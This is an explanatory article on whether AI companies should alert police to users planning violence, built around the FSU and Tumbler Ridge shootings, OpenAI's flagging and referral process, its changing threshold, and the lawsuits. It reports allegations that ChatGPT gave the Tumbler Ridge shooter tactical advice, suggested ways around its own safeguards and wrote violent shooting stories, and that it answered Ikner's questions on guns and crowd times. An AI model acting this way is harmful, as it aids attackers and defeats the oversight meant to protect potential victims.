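# Whether AI companies should alert police to users who appear to be planning violence

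## The two shootings and the question they raised

ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions and requests in ordinary language, has hundreds of millions of users. Its maker, the San Francisco company OpenAI, uses automated systems to search users' conversations for signs of serious danger, and staff read some of the chats these systems flag. In certain cases the company sends a user's details or chats to the police without being asked, which it calls a referral. Its stated threshold for a referral is "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", according to a company blog post quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026).

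Two mass shootings led to a public dispute over whether an AI company should alert the police when a user appears to be planning violence, and whether the law should require it to. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in the Canadian province of British Columbia. The accused FSU gunman and the Tumbler Ridge shooter had both brought up shootings with ChatGPT beforehand. Dozens of lawsuits followed, along with a criminal investigation of OpenAI in Florida.

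### Florida State University, April 2025

Shortly before noon on 17 April 2025, a gunman opened fire near the FSU student union. He ran in and out of the building for about three minutes, until a campus police officer shot and wounded him. Two men, Robert Morales and Tiru Chabba, died. FOX 35 Orlando's *FSU police officer shot school shooting suspect while 'straddling' his motorcycle* summarises a grand jury's almost second-by-second account of the attack.

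Schneider (2026), in *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI*, and several other reporters give the number of injured as six, while the grand jury gave five. In *Statement from Chief Revell* (Revell, 2025), issued on the evening of the attack, the city's police chief explained that gunfire injured five people and one more was hurt while trying to run away. WTXL's *Grand jury indicts FSU shooting suspect on murder, attempted murder charges* (2025) reported that the grand jury indicted Phoenix Ikner, a 20-year-old FSU student, on two counts of first-degree murder and seven of attempted first-degree murder. The attempted murder counts outnumber the injured, but attempted murder does not require a wound, and in the grand jury's timeline the gunman began by aiming at a student with a gun that failed to fire.

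Ikner has pleaded not guilty, PBS reported. Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. According to WTXL, the trial has moved from October 2026 to 8 June 2027, partly because the defence still has to work through questions about Ikner's mental state.

In May 2025, the grand jurors found that nobody had received an early warning. They saw no threats in Ikner's school and college records and no history of mental health problems, and they concluded that the gunman had chosen his victims at random. By April 2026, the local State Attorney's Office had released more than 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, going back to March 2024, which gave a fuller picture of the months before the attack.

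Many of the messages Orlando Weekly describes are ordinary. Ikner asked ChatGPT almost every day about homework, haircuts, clothes, his weight or how to write to women he liked. He also made a string of suicidal statements, the last on the night before the shooting. He asked about far-right ideas and, at least three times, about Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Orlando Weekly quotes no message in which Ikner said he intended to attack anyone.

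On the morning of 17 April, Ikner's questions became more specific. He asked how the country would react to a shooting at FSU, how many victims it takes to attract national news coverage, and when the student union was busiest. He also asked about ammunition and handling guns. ChatGPT answered without asking why he wanted to know, though it once offered to help him choose a firearm if he explained what he wanted it for. He asked his last question, about a gun, three minutes before the shooting began.

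OpenAI says that it learned of the attack in late April 2025, found an account it believed to be Ikner's, and gave the information to the police without being asked. In a statement reported in Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, OpenAI spokeswoman Kate Waters said that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from public sources online and had not encouraged anything harmful. The company did not answer reporters' questions about how its reporting system works. Nothing made public so far shows that the system had flagged Ikner before the shooting.

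### Tumbler Ridge, February 2026

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at their home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed an education assistant and five children, four aged 12 and one aged 13, before killing herself. Newsday reported that the attack injured 25 other people.

OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar from ChatGPT eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter of 26 February 2026 to Evan Solomon, Canada's minister for artificial intelligence. An automated system had detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether the account warranted a referral. They found a violation, and OpenAI shut the account. It did not contact the police because, in O'Leary's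 words, "we did not identify credible and imminent planning that met our threshold".

O'Leary did not mention that staff had disagreed. According to Mother Jones (2026), a group of employees debated whether to notify the police, and company leaders decided that the case fell short of the threshold. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the story, and OpenAI later confirmed it. The families now suing OpenAI allege that the team that reviewed the chats found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended calling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, but that officials responsible for public relations overruled the team. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Bond that political and public relations considerations had played no part and that the executive whom the plaintiffs blame had not been involved. His denial concerns who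 made the decision and why, so it does not contradict the earlier reports that some staff had wanted to alert the police.

Only part of what the reviewers read in June 2025 is public. Lawyers for Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter gravely wounded, say in their complaint that the automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". In September 2026 Mother Jones reported that the user had sought advice about mass-killing scenarios set in a real, famous shopping mall. The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026) pointed out that the magazine did not disclose its sources. If the report is accurate, the chats included a real location, which makes them harder to dismiss as fantasy. But Van Rootselaar attacked a school eight months later, not the mall, and nobody has reported that she gave a date.

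After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account, and OpenAI's system for recognising banned users who return did not catch it. O'Leary wrote that the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public, and then shared it with the police. The Gebala family's lawyers argue that the June 2025 ban was little more than a deactivation, which OpenAI's help pages told users how to get around.

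Details of the later conversations came out slowly. Mother Jones reported in September 2026 that ChatGPT had given Van Rootselaar tactical advice through the second account and had suggested ways to get around its own safeguards. OpenAI did not respond when The Canadian Press asked about the article. In early December the company lost a bid to keep the shooter's chat logs secret, according to the headline of Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*. A few days later The Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge, B.C., shooter* (2026) described an amended complaint in a lawsuit by Mark Stacey, the husband of the education assistant who died. Stacey alleges that in the months before the attack Van Rootselaar repeatedly asked ChatGPT for stories in which she carried out shootings, and that it wrote a series of them. A court should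 be able to check this allegation against the logs.

The FBI alleges that Van Rootselaar also discussed her plans with a person, James Bryant, on the messaging service Discord, and that Bryant gave her money. In October 2026 US prosecutors charged Bryant, a 30-year-old from Washington state who uses female pronouns and goes by Melody, with conspiracy to murder persons in a foreign country. In August 2025, two months after OpenAI's ban, Van Rootselaar allegedly told Bryant on Discord that she wanted to carry out a mass shooting. Discord reported the conversation to the authorities shortly after the attack, according to *‘I shot them’* (Holliday, 2026). If the FBI's transcript is right, the most explicit statement of intent published so far was made on Discord, not on OpenAI's service. Mother Jones reported that police in the area had also learned of other worrying behaviour by Van Rootselaar.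 A referral from OpenAI in June 2025 would have added to what they already knew.

O'Leary told Solomon in February that OpenAI had since revised its criteria and would refer the same account to police if it were discovered today. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a letter to the town dated 23 April 2026, quoted in Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*, that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". Maya Gebala's mother, Cia Edmonds, rejected it as belated and hollow.

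### Where the two cases part

In the Tumbler Ridge case, an automated system flagged the user, trained staff read the chats, and someone at the company with authority considered calling the police and decided against it. The families' central complaint is that the company did not share what it knew. They can point to the decision and the month it was made, and the chief executive has said he regrets that decision.

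As far as anyone has shown, nobody at OpenAI had looked at Ikner's conversations before the FSU attack, so there was no such decision in that case. The complaint there is mainly about ChatGPT's answers. It told a young man who had talked of suicide, and who was asking about shootings at his own university, how guns work and when the building would be full. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, in reply to one of the FSU lawsuits, denied having any duty to warn and said it had no way of knowing the shooter's plans. OpenAI's claim that it didn't know is much stronger in Florida than it would be in British Columbia, where it had flagged and read the chats on the first account, whatever it missed on the second.

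The cases also differ in timing. OpenAI had eight months between the June 2025 ban and the Tumbler Ridge attack, which was ample time for a police visit but also long enough for people to stop paying attention to a reported danger. Ikner's most alarming questions came within a few hours of the shooting. To warn the Tallahassee police from those messages alone, OpenAI would have had to detect them, have a person read them, identify the user and reach an officer before noon. The chatbot could have declined to answer without any of these steps.

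The two cases overlap more in court. The family of an FSU victim sued OpenAI in May 2026. According to PBS, the family objects to ChatGPT's answers and also argues that OpenAI should have built it to alert someone when police might need to investigate a specific plan for imminent harm. The Tumbler Ridge families accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the attack as well as failing to report it. Reports about the shooter's later chats have given the aiding and abetting claim more support than it had in the spring. Each set of plaintiffs has therefore adopted part of the other's argument, which can obscure how different the underlying demands are.

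### Three duties

Three separate obligations are at issue, but people who call for AI companies to "do something" about dangerous users often have only one in mind.

A duty to monitor is an obligation to look for dangerous users. OpenAI was already looking voluntarily when its automated system detected Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025. If the law required companies to look, a court could ask whether OpenAI had looked well enough. Her second account would be the obvious case to examine, because OpenAI's system for catching returning users missed her.

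A duty to report would require a company to tell the police about a dangerous user. It would have been relevant in June 2025, when OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar without contacting the RCMP. But the duty applies only to dangers the company knows about, so it would have done little in the FSU case unless OpenAI also had to look for them. It could even give companies a reason to look less, since they would not have to report what they had not seen.

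A duty not to assist requires a company to keep its chatbot from helping a user who may be planning violence. Ikner's questions on the morning of the attack are an example of the requests it would cover. The company can meet this duty by having the chatbot refuse or redirect the conversation. No employee has to read the chat or learn the user's name, so the duty intrudes far less on users' privacy than monitoring or reporting does. It also does less to stop the person, who can look for the same information elsewhere. OpenAI argues that the facts Ikner received were widely available.

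A company can meet one of these obligations and fail another. If OpenAI had reported Van Rootselaar to the RCMP in June 2025, ChatGPT might still have written violent stories for her that winter. The police would still have known nothing about Ikner if ChatGPT had refused all his questions about guns.

### Four views

Those who have taken sides fall roughly into four camps, although some people belong to more than one.

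The Tumbler Ridge families and their lawyers argue that a company that identifies a user as a threat to others must warn the police, and should be liable to the victims if it does not. Some critics want regulation to require such warnings rather than leaving the matter to lawsuits. One of them, Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people now checking the safety systems are those who make money from the product.

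Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, and the FSU plaintiffs argue that a company should be held responsible for what its chatbot tells a would-be killer, much as a person would be for giving the same advice.

OpenAI maintains that deciding whether to refer a user to police involves hard judgements about ambiguous conversations. It says its own trained staff, with help from outside experts, should make these judgements case by case while protecting the privacy of the great majority of users, who threaten nobody.

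Defenders of private communication object to the monitoring that comes before any referral. They argue that companies should not watch people's private chats for the police at all, because that means watching everyone who confides in a chatbot when very few of them are dangerous.

### Main events, April 2025 to December 2026

- **17 April 2025:** A gunman kills two people at Florida State University. Gunfire injures five others, and a sixth person is hurt while fleeing.
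- **Late April 2025:** OpenAI finds an account it believes to be Phoenix Ikner's and informs the police.
- **14 May 2025:** A grand jury's indictment charges Ikner with two murders and seven attempted murders.
- **June 2025:** OpenAI bans Jesse Van Rootselaar's first ChatGPT account and does not tell the police.
- **10 February 2026:** Van Rootselaar kills eight people in Tumbler Ridge, then herself.
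- **26 February 2026:** OpenAI tells the Canadian government that it would refer the banned account if it found it today.
- **9 March 2026:** Maya Gebala's parents sue OpenAI in British Columbia, as The Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026) reported.
- **21 April 2026:** Florida's attorney general announces a criminal investigation of OpenAI.
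- **23 April 2026:** Altman signs his letter of apology to Tumbler Ridge.
- **29 April 2026:** Families of seven Tumbler Ridge victims sue OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco.
- **May 2026:** The family of an FSU victim sues OpenAI in federal court.
- **June 2026:** The state of Florida brings a civil suit against OpenAI and Altman.
- **2 September 2026:** Thirty more people who were at the Tumbler Ridge school during the attack file complaints.
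- **24 September 2026:** Mother Jones publishes its account of the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT.
- **6 October 2026:** US prosecutors announce the conspiracy charge against Bryant. A grand jury indicts her eight days later, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. grand jury indicts alleged Tumbler Ridge conspirator James Bryant* (2026).
- **October 2026:** OpenAI asks a Florida federal court to dismiss three FSU lawsuits, as Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reported.
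- **Early December 2026:** OpenAI loses its attempt to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat logs secret.
- **8 December 2026:** The Canadian Press reports the allegation that ChatGPT wrote violent stories for the shooter.

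## How a chat reaches the police

On 28 April 2026, five days after Altman signed his apology to Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI published *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a step-by-step account of how it handles violent users. It describes several decisions between the first automated flag and a referral, including a deeper investigation for a small number of cases. The company left out the criteria its investigators use, so outsiders know the order of the steps but cannot predict how a particular case would end.

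### From a message to a referral

Martin, an invented user aged 34, has lost his job at a warehouse and blames his supervisor. In his first week out of work, he asks ChatGPT to help him write a complaint to the company. Two weeks later, he asks how newspapers covered past workplace shootings. Late one night in the fifth week, he writes that his supervisor "won't be laughing much longer", mentions that he now has a gun, and asks how many people usually work an evening shift. He never says he will attack anyone and gives no date.

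ChatGPT's replies are the earliest safeguard. OpenAI trains the chatbot to refuse requests for instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully help someone commit violence. It still wants ChatGPT to answer neutral questions about violence asked for historical or educational reasons, without giving operational detail. Martin's question about newspapers could easily be one of these. His question about the evening shift also looks harmless by itself, and becomes alarming only next to his other messages.

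OpenAI acknowledges that some risks become clear only over a long conversation, or across several, and says it has made ChatGPT better at recognising them. The company had acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025) that its safeguards were less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training could degrade. Five weeks of messages from Martin would be harder for ChatGPT to assess than one blunt threat.

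Separate systems search users' chats for signs of danger. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) places this monitoring last, after two stages of training and a round of testing before release. The tools include classifiers, which sort messages by whether they appear to break a rule or show danger, and reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in steps before giving a result. OpenAI also uses blocklists of prohibited material and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. For typed messages like Martin's, OpenAI probably relies mostly on the classifiers and reasoning models.

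An AI company has to decide how strong a warning sign must be before its system flags a chat. A more sensitive setting sends more innocent people's conversations to human readers, while a less sensitive one misses more dangerous users. OpenAI has not said where it draws this line for violence, although O'Leary promised the Canadian government in February 2026 that the company would reassess the setting periodically. The setting is separate from the threshold for calling the police, and it matters at least as much, because if no system flags Martin, nobody at OpenAI considers whether he is an imminent risk. As far as the public record shows, no human reviewer saw Ikner's conversations before the FSU shooting.

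Suppose a classifier flags Martin's late-night message. A trained reviewer reads it together with the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern in his earlier behaviour. OpenAI says it uses human reviewers because an automated system can detect a worrying signal without fully capturing what the user meant. Reviewers work inside secure systems, under confidentiality rules, with limited access to information about the user. Martin's reviewer might discover that he has spent the past month drafting a crime novel about a warehouse, and dismiss the flag. Without the novel, the reviewer would see a grievance against a real person, a gun and a question about when people are at work.

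The reviewer can dismiss the case, give it low priority, find a violation that warrants a ban, or escalate it for closer study. A ban does not rule out escalation. In June 2025 OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar and also considered whether to refer her to police. The company aims to cut off access as soon as it finds a bannable offence. It may also close the user's other accounts, and it tries to detect new ones, but it failed to detect Van Rootselaar's.

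If OpenAI only bans Martin, he learns that the company has noticed him, but his supervisor and the local police do not. OpenAI also stops seeing what he writes, unless he returns under another account and its systems recognise him. The ban stops ChatGPT from helping him but does little to reduce the danger.

OpenAI escalates a limited subset of cases for a more in-depth investigation. Investigators assess the overall level of risk against what the company calls structured criteria, which suggests that they answer the same questions in every case so that the result depends less on who is on duty. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. Martin's investigator would probably weigh the identifiable target and the gun against the lack of a date or declared plan.

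OpenAI notifies the police if the case meets the threshold of imminent and credible risk. It has not said who makes the final decision, how quickly, or exactly what it hands over. It is also not always obvious which police force should receive the information. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a Brazilian case in which OpenAI gave its information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The arrested man's lawyer argues that investigators received only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. O'Leary promised to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police so that referrals there would arrive faster.

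OpenAI may not tell users that it has referred them to the police. The company says it handles most enforcement, including bans for violence, directly with the user, but it does not say whether it tells people about referrals. There may be good reasons not to, because a warning could prompt a dangerous person to act sooner or destroy evidence. But if Martin really was writing a novel, he might first learn of the referral from an officer at his door. Users can appeal enforcement decisions, and a successful appeal could restore Martin's account, but the police would still have the information OpenAI gave them.

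In August 2025 OpenAI said that it was not referring self-harm cases to police, citing "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions". ChatGPT instead points users who threaten only themselves to a crisis line and, in the most serious cases, to emergency services. Under this policy Ikner's suicidal statements alone would not have led to a referral, even if a reviewer had read them all.

### How the threshold changed

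The August 2025 post was mainly about users in mental distress, with a passage on police in the middle. OpenAI wrote that it sent the conversations of users planning to harm others to a small team that could ban accounts, and that the company might refer the most urgent cases to police. Al-Sibai, writing for the news site Futurism, noticed the passage within days and reported that people were angry to discover OpenAI was scanning users' chats. The public objection then was that the company reported too much. OpenAI had banned Van Rootselaar two months earlier without telling the police, but outsiders did not know this yet.

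In October 2025 OpenAI explained a little more about its monitoring in a report on scams, cyberattacks and government-linked influence campaigns. It wrote that it looks for patterns of behaviour "rather than isolated model interactions" (quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*). That approach suits a criminal network that uses the service for weeks, but it is harder to apply to one person who goes from asking about homework to asking about ammunition in a single morning.

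OpenAI faced the opposite complaint after the Tumbler Ridge attack. A company spokeswoman told *The Wall Street Journal* what the threshold for a referral had been in June 2025, and The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* repeats her statement. Canadian ministers then summoned the company to a meeting. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that Solomon said they had left disappointed by the lack of "concrete changes", and that the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation unless OpenAI moved quickly. O'Leary's letter came two days after the meeting.

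| Date | OpenAI's wording of the threshold | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others" | The Decoder |
| August 2025 | "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | "an imminent and credible risk" | O'Leary |
| April 2026 | "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others" | OpenAI |

The June 2025 wording comes from a statement OpenAI made after the shooting, so it is weaker evidence than a document from that time. The later versions come from OpenAI's own published or official texts. Between August 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI dropped the words "serious physical". Read literally, the newer threshold also covers lesser harms, such as a credible threat of a minor assault, but OpenAI has not announced that it widened the threshold and may just have shortened the phrase. In August 2025 OpenAI also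 wrote that it "may" refer a case that met the threshold, while in April 2026 it wrote that it notifies the police.

The clearest change concerns the evidence for a referral. O'Leary told Solomon that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a user might be dangerous without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack. The April post repeated this publicly. Neither text states that the old criteria required all three, but the explanation makes sense only if a missing element used to count heavily against a referral. Martin, for example, has a target and a gun but has mentioned no date. Under the newer criteria, the missing date would not by itself rule out a referral.

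The revised standard still requires imminent danger. Few people would call a shooting eight months away imminent, yet O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer Van Rootselaar's account. OpenAI may judge imminence by what the user seems ready to do when the reviewer reads the chat, whatever happens afterwards. Or it may have kept the word "imminent" for a test that now depends mostly on credibility. The company has not said which approach its reviewers follow, but O'Leary committed it to further work on how it assesses imminent and credible risk.

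The timing of the change is also vague. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun consulting mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts on the criteria "several months ago", which was before the shooting. She did not say when the looser criteria took effect, or whether anyone had used them to reconsider accounts OpenAI had already banned. Osman (2026) reported in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that in March 2026 Solomon asked Altman to have the company reassess whether the RCMP should see each message it had flagged in the past year.

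His request shows a limit of any revised threshold. A new rule applies automatically to the next person a classifier flags, but it will not affect someone whom reviewers decided not to report last spring unless the company goes back to the old files. Such a review would take a lot of work, and some of the older chats would surely look less urgent after months without an attack. But the Tumbler Ridge case is the strongest argument for doing it, because the shooter was already in those files.

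### Staff who wanted to call the police

About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed Van Rootselaar's messages in 2025, The Decoder reported, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. Some saw warning signs of real violence and urged senior management to contact Canadian police. OpenAI said it had found the account while looking for "furtherance of violent activities", according to AP's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*.

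The disagreement extended beyond one user. *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement* (Wells, *The Wall Street Journal*) cites anonymous sources who described wider concern among employees about users who told ChatGPT of plans for real-world violence. Staff who lose an argument have reasons to tell their side of it. But OpenAI confirmed that it considered a referral, and it later decided to loosen the criteria, which makes the general complaint easier to believe.

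The employees who wanted to call the police may have been wrong, given the information they had. Reviewers see many disturbing chats, and most of the users who write them never attack anybody. Still, colleagues who read the same messages and applied the same threshold came to opposite conclusions. The words "credible" and "imminent" allowed either conclusion. Flexible criteria give future reviewers even more discretion, which should lead to fewer missed cases but makes it harder to show afterwards that a decision broke the rules.

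The debate also reached senior managers, whom OpenAI leaves out of its public description of the process. According to the April 2026 post, reviewers and investigators assess the user, experts help with hard cases, and the company notifies the police. That description omits when senior managers become involved and whether they can overrule the people who read the chats. The Tumbler Ridge families allege that managers did overrule them, for public relations reasons, and Kwon denies that motive. A published rule about who makes the final decision would not resolve their dispute over 2025, but it would make a similar dispute less likely.

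A better threshold for alerting police also helps only if somebody reads the chats in time. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing material it must review.

### Ending chats and alerting parents

Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) details several measures, announced by OpenAI on 30 October 2026, that take effect before a case reaches the police. ChatGPT will be able to close a conversation by itself if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously hurting someone. If it ends several chats with the same user for this reason, OpenAI may pause the account. The company still bans accounts that it finds have broken its rules on violent activity, so a pause gives it a milder option for users who worry it but have not clearly broken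 those rules.

ChatGPT will also respond more cautiously to requests for information that could be misused if a user's recent chats contain warning signs. It will give all users less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them, whatever their age or reason for asking. For instance, it will not reconstruct how an attacker obtained weapons, even if the facts are available elsewhere online. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* that people can still ask how an attack affected a community or how to spot warning signs. OpenAI defended ChatGPT's answers to Ikner by saying that the same facts were publicly available. Under the new rules, it no longer treats that as a sufficient reason to answer, at least on this subject.

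The new rules would affect Martin some time before any reviewer saw his messages. He would get a less detailed answer to his question about past shootings, and ChatGPT might end the conversation on the night he wrote about his supervisor. These measures serve the duty not to assist, but they also make it harder to tell which users should be reported, because a chat that ends early contains less evidence of what the person intends. Ending a chat may also cut off a conversation in which ChatGPT was urging someone to get help. OpenAI says it is developing the measures with mental health and violence prevention experts. It has not defined the warning signs it will look for, and it says its work on recognising them reliably is unfinished.

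Parents are a separate route to the police. In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let a parent link an account to a teenager's. Parents cannot read the conversations, but in rare cases, when the automated system and human reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, OpenAI may send them a notice containing only what is needed to keep the teenager safe. In July 2026 OpenAI extended these alerts to tell parents when it deactivates a teenager's account for breaking its rules on violence, Bot Mutiny reported. It is working on a similar alert for paused accounts. That month, OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) defended young people's use of ChatGPT, on condition that access comes with protections designed for them.

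An alert to a parent has some advantages over a referral. A parent may know whether the teenager has access to a gun, or whether a violent story is homework, and can act on a vague worry that would not justify a visit from the police. The alert works only if the family has linked its accounts and the parent responds well. It would not have helped with Ikner, who was 20. OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact who could receive a notice if the user seemed to need support, but a person planning an attack has little reason to sign up.

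Teenagers face stricter limits on content as well. ChatGPT will withhold practical information about weapons and security systems from them even when nothing suggests violent intent. OpenAI uses a system that estimates users' ages from signals such as behaviour. Adults placed in the under-18 version by mistake can prove their age through an outside company, Persona. Bot Mutiny pointed out that OpenAI gave no figure for how often such mistakes happen.

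### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also reports users to the police. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) discusses two referrals the company made within about six weeks in the late summer and autumn of 2026, one in San Francisco over an alleged threat to its chief executive and one in Florida over an alleged threat to a sheriff's office. The Florida arrest report describes a process much like OpenAI's, in which automated monitoring flagged the messages, a human team read them, and the company contacted the authorities.

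The public learned of those steps from a police document. Brinsa, a technology executive who writes about chatbot failures, found that Anthropic's policies state what it may do but not who decides, how fast, or what happens to conversations that staff read and do not report. The policies also set no published threshold. In the San Francisco case, the user wrote on a Friday afternoon that he had bought a rifle and named his target, and Anthropic notified the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell whether that was fast or slow by the company's own rules.

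OpenAI's one-sentence threshold leaves much undefined, but it has been useful to the company's critics. Solomon could ask why the June 2025 account had not met it, and O'Leary had to answer by reference to it. Anthropic's critics have no equivalent sentence to hold the company to. A detailed public standard would show a careful attacker what to leave unsaid, so neither company is likely to publish everything its reviewers look for. A company could still say who makes the decision and how soon after a flag without helping an attacker.

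### The planned Community Safety Report

In the October 2026 post, OpenAI announced a Community Safety Report, due in early 2027 and every six months after that. The first edition will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, it will explain how the company trains its systems to detect, investigate and respond to violence and other dangers, give anonymised examples, and include "relevant data" to support its findings.

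OpenAI has not said which data it will publish. Rijo observed that it has not committed to publishing referrals by country, the number of accounts it bans, or the number of chats that ChatGPT ends. The company promised to share "meaningful findings", but it can decide what is meaningful. So far it has released only one total, more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026, and no figures for earlier quarters.

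OpenAI already publishes comparable figures, so regular figures on police referrals would extend an existing practice. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for the content of users' conversations or files between January and June 2026, 620 requests for other user data, and 28 emergency requests. In the same six months, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearinghouse for reports of child sexual exploitation. These reports are more like police referrals than the government requests are, because OpenAI initiates them.

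The most informative version would give numbers for each step that Martin's chat might pass through: how many conversations the automated systems flagged, how many a person read, and how many users OpenAI then banned, investigated further or referred. If people read only a small share of the flagged conversations, that would suggest that reviewers were overwhelmed. If reviewers dismissed nearly everything they read, the classifiers would be exposing many innocent people's chats for little benefit. The total number of referrals alone would not show which of these problems OpenAI had.

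Even a thorough first edition would leave out the decisions that led to the dispute, because its coverage will start with July 2026, a year after OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar and four months after Solomon asked the company to reopen its old files.

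## The view that companies must warn police

OpenAI's published process gives nobody outside the company a say in whether it calls the police. The families of the Tumbler Ridge victims, Premier David Eby and the Province of British Columbia argue that a company must warn the police once it has read a user's chats, judged the danger real and banned the user, and that it should be accountable to the victims if it does not.

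### The argument from knowledge

Suppose Martin, the invented warehouse worker, is not writing a novel. An OpenAI investigator has read about the supervisor, the gun and the evening shift, and believes Martin may well kill someone. The investigator closes his account but doesn't warn the supervisor or the local police. If Martin shot his supervisor a month later, few people would think the investigator had done enough.

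Philosophers call the principle behind this reaction the duty of easy rescue. Under this duty, people ought to prevent grave harm to others, even strangers, when they can do so with little sacrifice. A passer-by who sees smoke coming from a house should ring the fire brigade, even if they did not start the fire and have never met the owner.

In June 2025, OpenAI was better placed than a passer-by to warn police. It had looked for this kind of danger, its staff had read the user's own words, and it was sure enough of what they had read to stop serving her. It could also reach police in another country, whatever the difficulty of finding the right officer. Staff Sergeant Kris Clark of the B.C. RCMP confirmed that the company contacted the force after the attack, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

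The ban shows that OpenAI found the chats unacceptable, but not that it expected a shooting. OpenAI bans people for breaking its rules, and a user can break a rule about violent content without being likely to hurt anyone. Mother Jones described the June 2025 decision as a ban for misuse. To argue that OpenAI expected a shooting, the families rely on what they say the investigators concluded.

Calling the police takes a trained OpenAI employee a few minutes, but a mistaken call could bring armed officers to the home of someone who was never going to hurt anyone. The argument is therefore strongest when people who assess threats for a living have read the chats and want to make the call, as the families allege happened here. It is weaker when a classifier has flagged a user but nobody has reviewed the case.

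The local police also had reason to worry about Van Rootselaar, since they had already dealt with her. But as far as anyone has shown, only OpenAI had read what she told ChatGPT.

Eby also said in September 2026 that AI companies "can't be trusted to regulate themselves", according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). He thinks governments have to protect children through lawsuits or regulation. Marple, the former OpenAI investigator, called the case a demonstration of "moral hazard" in Michigan Public's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). Moral hazard arises when the people who take a risk do not suffer the consequences. A company that reports a user may face angry customers and bad publicity, whereas other people die if it stays silent and is wrong. Marple wants laws that make reporting mandatory.

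### The lawsuits

Cia Edmonds and her daughters, Maya and Dahlia Gebala, brought the first claim, in the Supreme Court of British Columbia, on 9 March 2026. The Western Standard reported that they sued five OpenAI entities, including the OpenAI Foundation. Maya was trying to lock a library door during the attack. According to the claim, as described in Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting*, she has a catastrophic brain injury and paralysis on her right side.

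The family's lawyers said they wanted "the whole truth about how and why" the shooting happened. They also wanted accountability, redress for the family's losses and to prevent another such attack. By then, Altman had agreed to apologise publicly, according to Eby. Medicine Hat News (2026) reported that the local member of Parliament, Bob Zimmer, said an apology was not enough.

Seven suits followed on 29 April in federal court in San Francisco, this time against Altman as well as OpenAI. Five concerned people who had died and two concerned injured survivors, according to Q107's *B.C. government pursues legal action against OpenAI after Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*. One of the seven was a new complaint on Maya's behalf.

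These families accuse OpenAI of negligence for failing to report the first account and failing to act on the second. They also say that ChatGPT was a defective product that encouraged violent thinking, and that OpenAI aided and abetted the shooting. Only the negligence claim depends on a duty to warn. A jury could reject the negligence claim and still find ChatGPT defective, or decide that OpenAI should have called the RCMP even if ChatGPT had answered every message perfectly.

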